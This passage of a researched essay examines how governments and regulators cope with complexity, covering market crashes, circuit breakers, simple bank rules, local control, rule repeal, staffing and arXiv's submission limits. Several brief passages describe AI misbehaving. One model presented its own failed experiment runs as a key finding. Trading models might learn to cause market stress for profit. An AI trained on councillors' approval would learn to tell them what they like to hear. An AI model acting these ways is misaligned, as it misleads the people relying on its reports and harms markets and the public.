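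Markets can crash without algorithms. American shares fell by 22.6% on 19 October 1987, when people on a single exchange floor did most of the trading. Algorithms made the crash of 2010 so fast that nobody could work out what was happening before it was over. Wiener had warned of this danger fifty years earlier.

### Knight Capital

Even a firm that owns an algorithm can lose track of it. Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares. Before the market opened on 1 August 2012, it installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent out its orders. A technician missed the eighth, which still contained a trading function that Knight had stopped using years earlier. The new software reused the signal that had once switched that function on. When customers' orders arrived, the old function sent out further orders without registering that the customers' orders had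 already been filled.

Knight's staff could have shut the system down at any moment. Instead they looked for the fault while the system kept trading, and they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, so the old function ran on those as well. In about 45 minutes Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks and lost more than $460 million. The SEC found that Knight's computers had sent its staff 97 emails about the problem before trading began, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and its staff did not act on them.

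Knight had full formal control of its software but lacked effective control, because its staff did not understand what the software was doing or what their corrections would do. The SEC had proposed a rule on brokers' risk controls in January 2010 and adopted it that November, but the rule did not prevent the failure. Knight became the first firm the SEC penalised under it. The damage stayed mostly within Knight, which needed a rescue from other investors within days, and the market as a whole kept working.

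### Seeing more

Regulators responded to the crash of 2010 partly by trying to collect more data on trading. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that would track every order for American shares and options from start to finish. Roberts (2015), in *5 years on, the effort to prevent another ‘flash crash’ is lagging*, reported that the ten organisations in charge still had not chosen a company to build it. The SEC approved their plan in 2016, and the exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024.

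The cost rose because the market grew while the exchanges were building the system. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the agency expected in 2016 that running the database would cost about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. The plan had allowed for 14.6 trillion records a year, and the database took in 154 trillion events in 2024. Price quotes for options alone rose from about 8.8 billion on a typical day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion by March 2025.

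The exchanges and brokers that fund the database also fought over who should bear its cost. In July 2025 a federal court struck down the funding plan after a challenge by the trading firm Citadel Securities and an industry group, but delayed the ruling's effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the SEC cut costs by shortening how long the system must keep data and reducing some of the processing. The 2026 budget is about $156 million, still almost three times the original estimate.

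Privacy concerns have also limited the database. The SEC has let the exchanges remove investors' names, addresses and years of birth, so investigators who want to know who placed an order must also use an older system. In April 2026 the SEC opened a review of the whole project, and the law firm Katten notes in *The CAT’s Ninth Life* that abolishing it is one option under review. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, argues in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* that the SEC should take over the database and pay for it from its own budget.

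The audit trail would make another investigation of the stock market much easier. But firms report to it by the following morning, so it can't help anyone stop a crash that lasts twenty minutes. Because it leaves out futures, it also would not have recorded the E-mini sale that SEC staff blamed for the crash. Regulators can use it to work out afterwards what happened, which they need to do to punish fraud and write better rules.

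### Needing to see less

Regulators also looked for rules that would work even if they did not understand what was happening. Within weeks of the crash, they introduced automatic pauses for individual shares, which they later replaced with price bands known as "limit up/limit down". For most of the day, a large company's shares may trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, nobody can buy or sell below $38 or above $42, so a trade at one cent is impossible. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. The SEC also banned stub quotes.

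Regulators also tightened the market-wide circuit breaker. Trading in all shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless it is late in the day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day.

These rules need very little information. In the terms of Ashby's law of requisite variety, they group an enormous number of possible disturbances by their effect on one number, the price. The response is the same whether the cause is a clumsy sale, a spoofer or a faulty server.

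The bands had a severe test on 24 August 2015, when worries about China sent the Dow down by almost 1,100 points within minutes of the opening. They paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. No large company's shares traded at a cent, but the pauses disrupted the pricing of exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and made up many of the halted securities. Dealers could not tell what a fund was worth when trading in some of its shares had stopped or not yet begun, so they offered very low prices or none, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held. Even a rule that applies whatever the cause of a price move can have complicated effects when it is triggered hundreds of times at once. The exchanges later changed how they reopen trading after a pause.

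The market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. On three of those days the S&P 500 closed lower than when trading had stopped, because investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time. Each halt gave people 15 minutes to think and find buyers, but prices could not recover until governments and central banks acted.

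A badly designed circuit breaker can do harm. China introduced one in January 2016 that halted trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. The limits were so close together that investors rushed to sell after the first halt in case they were shut out for the day. The authorities suspended the breaker after it closed the market twice in four days.

The American rules also do not cover every market. On 15 October 2014 the price of United States government bonds jumped and fell back within minutes for no obvious reason. Five agencies investigated for nine months and found no single cause. Stephen Bruel, an analyst, told WatersTechnology in 2010 that regulators could make flash crashes rarer and easier to manage, but could not rule them out without extreme measures that would curtail innovation.

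### AI in markets and in their supervision

The algorithms of 2010 mostly followed rules that people had written. AI agents can devise their own strategies, although few appear to be trading yet. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, reported in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for less risky work such as research, but warned that this could change quickly. In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to a parliamentary committee in April 2026, the Bank judged that advanced AI did not yet threaten the financial system as a whole, but that the risks were likely to grow, perhaps rapidly.

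Breeden's main worry about trading is herding, in which many agents respond to the same event in the same way. Suppose ten firms each use a different model, and each model has an independent 10% chance of misreading some news and selling everything. The chance that all ten do so is one in ten billion. If all ten firms use the same model, that chance could be as high as one in ten. Real firms fall somewhere in between, since they may buy different models trained on much the same data.

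Trading models might also learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it, a possibility raised by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). A regulator would find this harder to prove than Sarao's spoofing, because it could happen without anyone at the firm intending it.

The parliamentary committee had accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected this and said it was already running simulations. It is working with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to test which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden wants to know whether markets need new automatic limits or "kill switches" that could stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She thinks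 it unrealistic to expect a person to approve every action an agent takes.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, reported in October 2025 that most of them had only begun to monitor how financial firms use AI and lacked comparable data. In June 2026 it opened a consultation on good practice for firms that adopt AI.

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, thinks the authorities need to go much further. With Andreas Uthemann, he argues that a financial crisis that once took days or weeks to develop could happen in minutes or hours if banks' AI systems all started selling or stopped lending together. Officials who still gather data by letter and convene a committee would act too late. He therefore wants central banks to have their own AI systems, linked directly to those of private firms, so that they could find out how a firm would react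 to a measure before trying it. He also proposes emergency lending that starts automatically when set conditions are met.

Danielsson's argument is strongest for banking, where the warning signs are harder to read than a share price. A central bank can't simply halt a bank run without cutting off people's access to their money. But crises are rare and differ from one another, so a supervisor's AI would have few examples to learn from. Private systems could also learn how the official one reacts and exploit that, for example by taking larger risks once they could predict when emergency lending would start. He raised similar problems himself in earlier work.

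Control is also a problem, because officials can hardly check their AI's advice before acting on it if a crisis lasts ten minutes. They would regain some ability to follow the market, but only by relying on an AI they did not understand, much like the president Altman imagined. Automatic lending avoids part of this problem, because officials can set its conditions in advance, as they do with a circuit breaker. Breeden's suggestions for AI in supervision are more modest. She would use it to combine data and simulate how a crisis might unfold, which leaves officials time to question the results.

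### How far government resembles a market

The history of trading supports part of the argument from complexity. Firms handed decisions to machines because competition rewarded it, and regulators lost the ability to follow those decisions as they happened. But regulators could still stop trading and live with the consequences, which is an important part of effective control. They kept this power by automating it, since no official could have acted quickly enough. A computer applies the 7% limit, but people chose it in advance and can change it.

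Governments would find circuit breakers harder to use in most of their work, because a circuit breaker needs a number that quickly shows when something is wrong. Markets produce a price many times a second, but a benefits office has no comparable number to show that its software has begun refusing valid claims. The office could track the share of claims refused, but that share might also rise because more unqualified people had applied. It might not change at all if the software wrongly refused some people and wrongly paid as many others.

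Markets are also easier to stop. Exchanges close every night and every weekend, so traders expect interruptions and have procedures for starting again, though the SEC notes that exchanges are pushing to extend their trading hours. Hospitals, border posts and power grids run continuously, so staff would have to take over at once if their software were stopped.

Exchanges can undo some of the damage by cancelling trades. After the flash crash, they cancelled trades in 286 securities at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. An investor who had sold a $40 share for $16 got it back, while one who had sold it for $17 did not. The exchanges were stricter with Knight Capital and cancelled its trades in only six stocks. Cancelling a trade returns the money and shares to their previous owners. A family that loses its home after being wrongly refused benefits may receive the missing payments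 a year later, but may not be able to get the home back because someone else lives there.

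## Managing complexity without giving up control

Circuit breakers let regulators stop a market they could not follow, using a rule anyone can understand. They count against the third premise of the argument from complexity, that only AI can close the gap between what governing demands and what human institutions can do. A government that has fallen behind could also write simpler rules, leave more decisions to local people, repeal rules it no longer needs, or slow down and hire more staff.

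### Simple rules

The best-known case for simple rules is a speech to central bankers by Haldane and Madouros (2012), *The dog and the frisbee*. Andrew Haldane was then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, and Vasileios Madouros was an economist there. They said a dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze to the frisbee stays roughly constant. They thought bank regulators were relying on complicated rules instead. The first international agreement on bank capital, the Basel Accord of 1988, was 30 pages long, and a bank could do the calculations with pen and paper. The third, agreed in 2010, was 616 pages long, and a large bank might need several million calculations to comply.

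A bank's capital is the money its owners stand to lose before anyone else does. Regulators can divide it by the bank's total assets to get the leverage ratio, or first weight each asset by how risky it seems to get the risk-weighted ratio. Suppose a bank has $5 billion of capital, $50 billion of government bonds and $50 billion of company loans. Its leverage ratio is 5%. If regulators give the bonds a weight of zero and the loans full weight, its risk-weighted ratio is 10%.

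Haldane and Madouros tested whether risk-weighted ratios or leverage ratios would have given better warning of the financial crisis. They studied about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006, 37 of which later failed or needed government rescue. The leverage ratios of those 37 were significantly lower than the survivors', by 1.2 percentage points on average, while the risk-weighted ratios of the two groups did not differ significantly.

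A follow-up by Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), *Taking uncertainty seriously*, covered 116 banks, 42 of which failed. A rule that flagged every bank with a leverage ratio below 4.15% would have caught 74% of the failures and wrongly flagged 35% of the survivors. The researchers picked that threshold after they knew which banks had failed, so the rule would probably do worse in a new crisis.

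Both comparisons are also less dramatic than they sound. In 2006, most of these banks reported risk weights from the 1988 accord, which sorted assets into only a few categories, so the crisis tested a very simple rule against a fairly simple one. The newer rules let banks estimate risks with their own models. To test them, Aikman and colleagues simulated thousands of years of loan defaults from records of corporate bonds. When the models used five years of data, losses exceeded the bank's capital ten times as often as the rules were designed to allow. With fixed weights, losses on the whole portfolio never exceeded capital. Fixed weights required more capital on average, but they still did better when scaled to require the same amount.

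Simple rules can win because detailed estimates need a lot of data. Imagine that a benefits agency wants to predict the fraud rate in each of 100 districts. The true rates average 10% and typically differ from that by 2 percentage points. The agency could assume 10% everywhere, or it could measure the rate in each district's recent cases. Statisticians divide the average squared error of such predictions into three parts:

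error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the error that comes from leaving out real differences, variance is the error that comes from chance in the sample, and noise is the error that no method can remove. Assuming a rate of 10% in every district misses by about 2 points, which gives a squared error of about 4 from bias and almost none from variance. Measuring each district removes the bias, but in a sample of 100 cases chance typically moves the measured rate by 3 points, for a squared error of 9, so the crude assumption is more accurate. With 400 cases per district, chance moves the rate by only 1.5 points, the squared error falls to 2.25, and measuring is more accurate. The two methods are equally accurate at 225 cases per district.

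If each district has 100 cases a year, the agency needs more than two years of records before the detail is useful. If fraudsters change their methods every year, it may never have enough relevant records, because older ones describe frauds that people no longer commit. Financial crises are an extreme case. Haldane and Madouros thought a system-wide crisis might happen only once or twice a century.

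A more powerful computer would not supply the missing records, but a better method could help. It would blend each district's own figure with the overall average, giving the district's figure more weight when it rests on more cases. In this example the blend would outperform both of the other methods, provided the agency knew how much the districts actually differed. The argument for simplicity is therefore an argument against false precision, and it could apply less to an AI that allowed for its own uncertainty.

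A more detailed measure can also work better in practice. When Haldane and Madouros repeated their test on about 8,500 American banks, most of them small, the risk-weighted ratio was a better predictor than the leverage ratio. They suggested that risks at small banks may be easier to measure, or that the leverage ratio may have lost its predictive value because American banks already had to meet a minimum and had bought riskier assets to compensate.

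That second possibility is the main objection to simple rules. Once regulators limit one number, firms look for risks that the number does not measure. *Leverage Ratio Arbitrage All Over Again* (2020), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog Liberty Street Economics, compared fifteen large American banks that faced a new leverage rule with the eighteen next largest, which did not. The fifteen moved into riskier securities once regulators settled the details in 2014, more than three years before they had to comply. The post found no similar shift in the banks' loans.

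A leverage rule can make banks safer even if they game it. Fatouh, Giansante and Ongena (2023), in *Leverage ratio, risk-based capital requirements, and risk-taking in the United Kingdom*, argue that banks under such a rule choose riskier assets but also have less debt relative to their capital, which makes insolvency less likely. Regulators can also use the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio together, as Haldane and Madouros proposed. If the bank in the example sold all its bonds and made company loans instead, its leverage ratio would stay at 5%, but its risk-weighted ratio would fall from 10% to 5%, and regulators would notice the change.

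Simple rules also make human control easier, because people can argue about them. The 2010 agreement set the minimum leverage ratio at 3%. Haldane and Madouros calculated that the largest banks would have needed more than 7% to be safe in the crisis. A legislator can take a side in that dispute without training in finance, but could hardly have an opinion on several million estimates. In *Regulatory complexity, uncertainty and systemic risk*, the Bank of Italy economist Trapanese sees the final version of the third accord as a step towards simplicity.

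### Leaving decisions to local people

Solving some problems takes a great deal of detailed knowledge, but no single person or office needs to have all of it. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that a central authority could never gather the knowledge it would need to plan an economy. Much of that knowledge concerns "particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper, for example, makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Statistics cannot convey such knowledge to a central authority, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality.

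Friedrich Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should decide, using prices to learn what they need to know about everyone else. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, although few of them know why the price rose. Like the two local controllers in the example of Ashby's law, each manufacturer handles only a small part of the problem, and the price coordinates their decisions.

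Hayek was writing about economic planning, and prices help much less with many of the things governments do, such as deciding who should receive benefits. The work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel Prize in economics in 2009, is closer to government. She studied forests, fisheries and other resources that many people share and can easily exhaust, and found that users often manage them well without a market or a central authority.

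Irrigation in Nepal is one of Ostrom's best cases. Government agencies run some canal systems, and farmers built and run others. Her colleague Wai Fung Lam compared the physical condition of the systems, the water that reached farmers at the far end, and the crops they grew. Farmers' systems did better on all three measures after he allowed for differences in the environment, and a later analysis of 229 systems confirmed that they performed better. The farmers met every year, agreed on their own rules, appointed monitors and punished rule-breakers. Neighbours can see who is taking too much water more easily than an official in Kathmandu, who would struggle to find out.

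The comparison may overstate the farmers' success, because the government may have stepped in where they had already failed to cooperate. This is less of a concern with an experiment in rural Colombia, where villagers played a game in which they decided how long to spend harvesting from a shared forest. In five villages, the researchers let the players talk to one another between rounds. In five others, they imposed the ideal limit and gave each player a 1 in 16 chance of inspection in each round. The villagers who could talk took less from the forest than those under the official rule. But real forests involve much more money and many more people than a game, and Ostrom acknowledged that many communities had tried and failed to manage shared resources.

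AI could weaken the case for making decisions locally. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI can turn what local people know into records that a head office can use, and can process far more of those records than managers could. They predict larger firms and less freedom for local managers, and find the early evidence largely consistent with this. *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on their work by the economist Avi Goldfarb, accepts that AI may centralise power.

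*Would AI-enabled communism work*, an essay in the Khaleej Times, agrees with Hayek and argues that if some knowledge cannot enter into statistics, even an all-powerful language model could not use it. Sensors could report the water level in every canal in Nepal, but it would be harder to record whether a particular farmer will keep a promise to his neighbours. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University describes another difficulty. Developers train statistical models to do well on average, which leads to worse results in rare situations, and the models may give no sign that a situation is rare. A village with unusual soil may be such a situation.

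Even if Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right, they have not shown that local people cannot cope. If a central AI ran Nepal's canals as well as the farmers do, the government would have two ways to run them, but the third premise requires that AI be the only way.

Some problems do not divide into local parts, though. If infections double every three days, an outbreak grows tenfold in ten days, so a district that waits that long to act can undo its neighbours' precautions. With climate change, each country pays for its own emissions cuts while the whole world shares the benefit, which tempts every country to leave the work to others. In *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change*, Ostrom doubted that a global policy alone could win enough trust to work. She recommended action at several levels, but also called a global regime "a necessity". Local efforts could begin to reduce emissions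 and push governments towards a global agreement, but could not replace one.

A problem may not need AI even if it can't be divided into smaller ones. Governments mostly know how to cut emissions but disagree about who should pay, much as the American states disagreed over the Colorado River. The case for AI is stronger in a pandemic, because officials have to combine reports from thousands of clinics and act within days.

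### Repealing rules

A government could also reduce the work its own rules create. Under a "one-in-one-out" scheme, a ministry that introduces a rule must remove an existing one or cut an equivalent cost. Eighteen democracies have adopted such schemes, according to Knill and colleagues. In 2011 Britain became the first member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to make this official policy. Canada, Germany, South Korea, Spain and the United States followed, and the European Commission announced its own version in 2022.

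Knill and colleagues doubt that the schemes do much. The schemes do not change politicians' reasons for adding rules and keeping old ones. Ministries usually police themselves, with no outside body to punish them if they cheat. It is often unclear what counts as one rule, and American agencies have exploited this by bundling more provisions into each rule. It is also hard to tell whether a scheme has worked, since the number of rules might have grown even faster without it.

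The evidence on "one in, one out" schemes is mixed. *Application of the 'One in, one out' approach*, a study for the European Parliament by Eager, Nacer and Douvillé (2024), found the European Commission's scheme relevant and useful. But Zink, Steinebach and Knill (2025) point out in *Administrative Complexity and the Challenges of Policy Accumulation* that European legislation keeps growing despite repeated attempts to streamline it. The OECD's *One-in, x-out*, a review of schemes in several countries, advises governments to settle many questions of method before adopting one.

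Even a successful scheme might leave overloaded agencies no better off, because the schemes mainly aim to reduce the work of complying with rules, not the agencies' work of enforcing them. Suppose a government abolishes a report that 10,000 farms must file each year and sends inspectors to a sample of farms instead. The scheme counts as a success because farmers save time, but the agency has more work than before.

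Sunset clauses make a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so a useless law disappears if nobody defends it. But the reviews take work. A legislature with 1,000 laws that each last ten years must review 100 a year. If a proper review takes 200 hours, that comes to 20,000 hours a year, or about a dozen full-time staff. A legislature that does not pay for those staff will be tempted to renew laws in batches without reading them, and then the clauses achieve nothing. A sunset clause can also do harm if a useful law lapses because of an unrelated political quarrel.

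AI could reduce the work both methods require by searching the law for rules that are obsolete, duplicated or contradictory. Suppose that 200 of a country's 10,000 regulations are obsolete, and that software detects 90% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 670 regulations, of which 180 were obsolete and 490 were still needed. Officials would have far less to read than if they reviewed all 10,000, but they would still have to check each flagged regulation to avoid repealing the 490 that were needed.

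This delegation would be unusual because it could leave the government less dependent on AI. Once the legislature had repealed the 180 regulations, people would have less law to administer and could do so without the software. But the software would only help find rules to repeal. If Knill and colleagues are right, it is harder to persuade politicians to repeal a rule that somebody still wants.

### Slowing down and hiring

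When decisions arrive faster than people can check them, a government can slow them by limiting their number, or it can employ more people to check them. Suppose a benefits office wants staff to re-examine one in every twenty of its software's decisions, each check takes half an hour, and the staff have 100 hours a week for checking. They can check 200 decisions, so the office should let the software make no more than 4,000 a week. If it wants more decisions, it has to hire more checkers first.

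A government can slow its lawmaking in the same way. Knill and colleagues report that formal procedures at the Danish Environmental Protection Agency require policymakers to assess whether a new environmental regulation is feasible before enacting it. In Germany, the federal employment agency negotiates with the government over labour market programmes, which gives it a chance to ask for the staff it will need.

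Delay protects people from mistakes that are hard to undo. If an office must wait 30 days before it stops someone's payments, a claimant can point out an error before missing the rent. But the delay also applies to correct decisions. Suppose the office decides to stop 1,000 payments of $1,000 a month, and 50 of those decisions are wrong. Waiting a month means paying $950,000 to people who do not qualify, or $19,000 for each person it protects, unless the office can recover some of the money. That may be worth it if the person would otherwise lose a home, but not if the office could correct the error within days. In an epidemic or a bank run, a month would be far too long to wait.

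Whether hiring is worth the money depends on what errors cost. The benefits office that cut its caseworkers from ten to two after buying software would spend $520,000 a year to rehire the other eight at $65,000 each, or $10 for each of the 52,000 claims it handles a year. The table shows what the office would pay to avoid one error, depending on how much the extra staff improved its decisions. All the figures are invented.

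| Share of decisions that are wrong | Errors avoided a year | Cost of avoiding one error |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 5% to 3% | 1,040 | $500 |
| Falls from 5% to 4% | 520 | $1,000 |
| Falls from 5% to 4.9% | 52 | $10,000 |

The appeal, the missed rent and the claimant's distress can easily bring the cost of a wrongly refused claim above $500. At $10,000 an error, the office might do better to spend the money on improving the software. Managers can find out which row applies to them by having trained staff re-decide a random sample of claims. An office that looks only at its wage bill will see the $520,000 saving but not the cost of the errors.

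Financial supervision is a warning against relying on staff numbers alone. Haldane and Madouros report that Britain had fewer than 80 financial supervisors in 1979 and almost forty times as many by the time of their speech. There was one supervisor for every 11,000 people working in finance in 1980, and one for every 300 by 2011. Yet no regulator predicted the financial crisis. Haldane and Madouros recommended a shorter rulebook and fewer, much more experienced supervisors, since rapid hiring can lower average experience.

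Their objection is strongest where the work depends on judging rare events. It is weaker for routine work such as inspecting farms, where England's Environment Agency was mainly short of people. Hiring takes time, so it cannot meet a sudden surge in cases. It also becomes steadily more expensive if the work keeps growing faster than the economy.

### Which problems remain

A simple limit works when one number gives early warning of harm and people cannot easily disguise it. Local control suits problems whose effects stay mostly local, and repeal suits work the government created for itself. Adding staff helps where people know how to do the job and can finish it in time. Together, these conditions cover a large part of ordinary administration, including most of the neglected inspections, permits and claims that researchers have documented.

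The remaining problems tend to combine several difficulties. An automated attack could spread across many government agencies' computer networks within minutes and look like normal traffic until it had done its damage. Hiring more staff would not stop it, and it would be over before local staff could share what they had seen. The AI-driven bank run that Danielsson fears is similar. Responding to such events probably requires some kind of automation, though not necessarily AI that sets its own aims. People can sometimes decide in advance what a machine should do, as they did with circuit breakers, but only if they can foresee roughly what will happen.

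For many other problems, AI is better than the alternatives but not necessary. A tax authority, for example, has millions of returns and can soon check whether its suspicions were right, so it has enough data for a detailed model. An AI might catch far more fraud than a simple rule or a team of inspectors. A government that refused to use it would lose revenue, but it could still collect taxes.

In most cases where governments have fallen behind, alternatives to handing control to AI exist but are politically hard. Paying for more staff means higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. Local control requires ministers to give up power, and repealing a rule angers those who benefit from it. Even the Byzantines simplified their state only when they ran short of money.

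Denmark's national agencies are evidence that governments have an alternative to handing control to AI, at least in environmental administration. Most governments may still refuse to pay what Denmark pays, and if they all refuse for long enough, the outcome may look the same as if they had never had a choice. But voters can reverse that decision, and they can at least ask what it would cost to keep people in charge, which was $10 a claim in the hypothetical benefits office.

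## What AI adds to government and what governments have delegated

The managers of the benefits office would want to know what it costs to keep people in charge and whether software could do the work as well for less. The fourth premise of the argument from complexity is that AI can close the gap in governments' capacity. By late 2026 AI could match skilled people at some of the tasks of governing. It was also adding to governments' work, because citizens and companies had started using it too.

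### What AI can do

Officials often need to predict things such as how many people will claim a benefit or whether an epidemic will spread. Metaculus, a forecasting website, tests how well AI does this by giving AI systems and people the same questions about future events. A typical question is how many cars Tesla will deliver in a given quarter. In the summer 2026 tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). If the teams had been equally good, chance would have produced a difference at least that large more than nine times in ten. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

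The result depends on picking good systems. A team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion using a different test, which compares AI with superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of accurate predictions.

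AI does less well at jobs that need judgement at several points. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave leading models tasks from its own work, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and graded the results as it would its staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a small experiment on other models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

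*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reported in November that none of six recent models met Epoch's staff standard on any task. Even so, Epoch staff now partly automate the making of basic charts, because one of the models, Claude Fable 5.1, could usually produce an acceptable one at the first attempt. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with more tasks as the models improve.

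### Questions without an answer key

People can check a forecast of Tesla's deliveries against the actual number, and they can check whether a computer program works. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models to do well on them. High scores on such tasks are therefore a poor guide to how a model would handle a question whose answer nobody can grade.

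Many questions that governments face are of this kind. Suppose a council can afford one of two flood barriers. A barrier in the town would protect 1,000 homes worth $400 million, and one in the valley would protect 2,500 homes worth $250 million. An AI might forecast every flood for the next fifty years, but the council would still have to decide whether to protect more property or more households. If the council trained the AI on which recommendations its members approved of, the AI would learn what councillors like to hear.

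Even the factual part of the decision is harder to check than an ordinary forecast, because the council needs to know what would happen with each barrier but will build only one. It could learn something from similar towns, or from trials if the policy were cheaper than a flood barrier. Forecasting tournaments like Metaculus's are an easier test, because they score predictions about what actually happened, not about what each choice would have led to.

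People have no known correct answers to check against on these questions either. They vote, bargain and go to court, and the losers often accept the result because they had a say in it. AI could make those arguments better informed, for example by showing each household its own risk under both plans. But predicting floods well does not give AI a better claim than the councillors have to decide whose homes should flood.

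There is also little commercial reason to find out how well AI governs. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) describes a new benchmark of 206 professional tasks. The benchmark omits government because it was designed to test models in the fields where the most advanced ones are most valuable, such as chip design, finance and law.

Disputed goals matter less for the work that overloaded agencies actually neglect. Officials mostly agree on what a correct permit looks like. Whether AI helps them with permits depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose that renewing a permit takes an official 10 hours. An AI drafts the renewal, the official spends 3 hours checking it, and 40% of the drafts are so poor that the official has to start again. The average renewal then takes

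3 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 hours,

and the same staff can complete 43% more renewals. If checking took 7 hours, the average would be 11 hours and the AI would slow the agency down. With this failure rate, the agency saves time only if checking takes less than 6 hours.

AI could probably narrow the gap in paperwork, and by a lot if its drafts kept improving. It would help less with work that someone has to do in person. England's Environment Agency could use software to choose which farms to inspect, but an inspector would still have to visit them.

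### The work that AI creates

Salem Lahlou, a computer scientist in Abu Dhabi, argues in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) that AI both causes and relieves overload. He thinks it produces more information than people can check, raises moral questions that societies have not settled, and connects systems in ways that make them fragile. But it could also filter information, summarise documents and help large groups find out where they agree. He worries most about a feedback loop in which overloaded governments regulate AI badly and badly regulated AI overloads them further. He also expects overloaded governments to give up on some regulation, which would leave companies freer to design products that overwhelm people.

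The loop is plausible, but Lahlou does not measure it. Most of his evidence comes from earlier research on social media, misinformation and lost jobs, and hardly any of it concerns government caseloads. He also cites Tainter as warning that societies risk collapse when complexity outpaces their capacity to manage it, although Tainter's theory is mainly about cost. The loop also doesn't have to be harmful, since an agency that cleared its backlog with AI would have more staff time for regulating AI.

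Public bodies had trouble with automated submissions years before the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in 2022. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, asked for comments on its plan to repeal rules on how internet providers treat traffic, and received more than 22 million. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student submitted using software. Many of the fakes shared the same wording, so officials could group them. A language model can word every comment differently, which prevents officials from grouping fakes this way.

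*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that by late 2024 AI had helped to write about 18% of the text in complaints to the American consumer finance regulator. The estimate does not measure whether people complained more often. Some may have used AI to write the same complaint more clearly, which could save the regulator time.

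### How arXiv rationed submissions

The clearest record of a rising load comes from arXiv, a free online archive where scientists post papers, usually before peer review. Its volunteer moderators check each submission against a set of rules, much as permit officers do, though arXiv is not a government body. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives the number of submissions in three Septembers, and the growth rates in the table follow from those numbers.

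| Month | Submissions | Average growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

The papers submitted in September 2026 led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers. arXiv allows authors to use AI tools that speed up research, and Boboris attributes part of the growth to these tools. Some may also reflect the boom in AI as a subject. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, according to the scientist Prachee Avasthi (2026).

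From 31 October 2025, arXiv took review articles and position papers in computer science only if a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review (Singh, 2025). In May 2026 it announced one-year bans for authors whose papers contained clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as references to works that do not exist. Experts on research integrity welcomed the bans but warned that arXiv might not be able to enforce them at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). Checking for false references takes time, and moderators were already short of it.

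On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris explained that the time it took to write a paper used to limit submissions in practice, and moderators had to restrain only the few people who went far beyond that limit. AI had removed it, so arXiv introduced the monthly cap as a "stopgap" while it worked out better practices and improved its tools.

Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, and the daily average rose by only about 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360. One month's figures cannot show whether the cap slowed the growth, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

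The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out a loophole in the cap. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so large teams can take turns. Ten co-authors could submit 20 papers a month between them. The cap also doesn't affect people who used to write one paper a year and now write four, because they never reach the limit.

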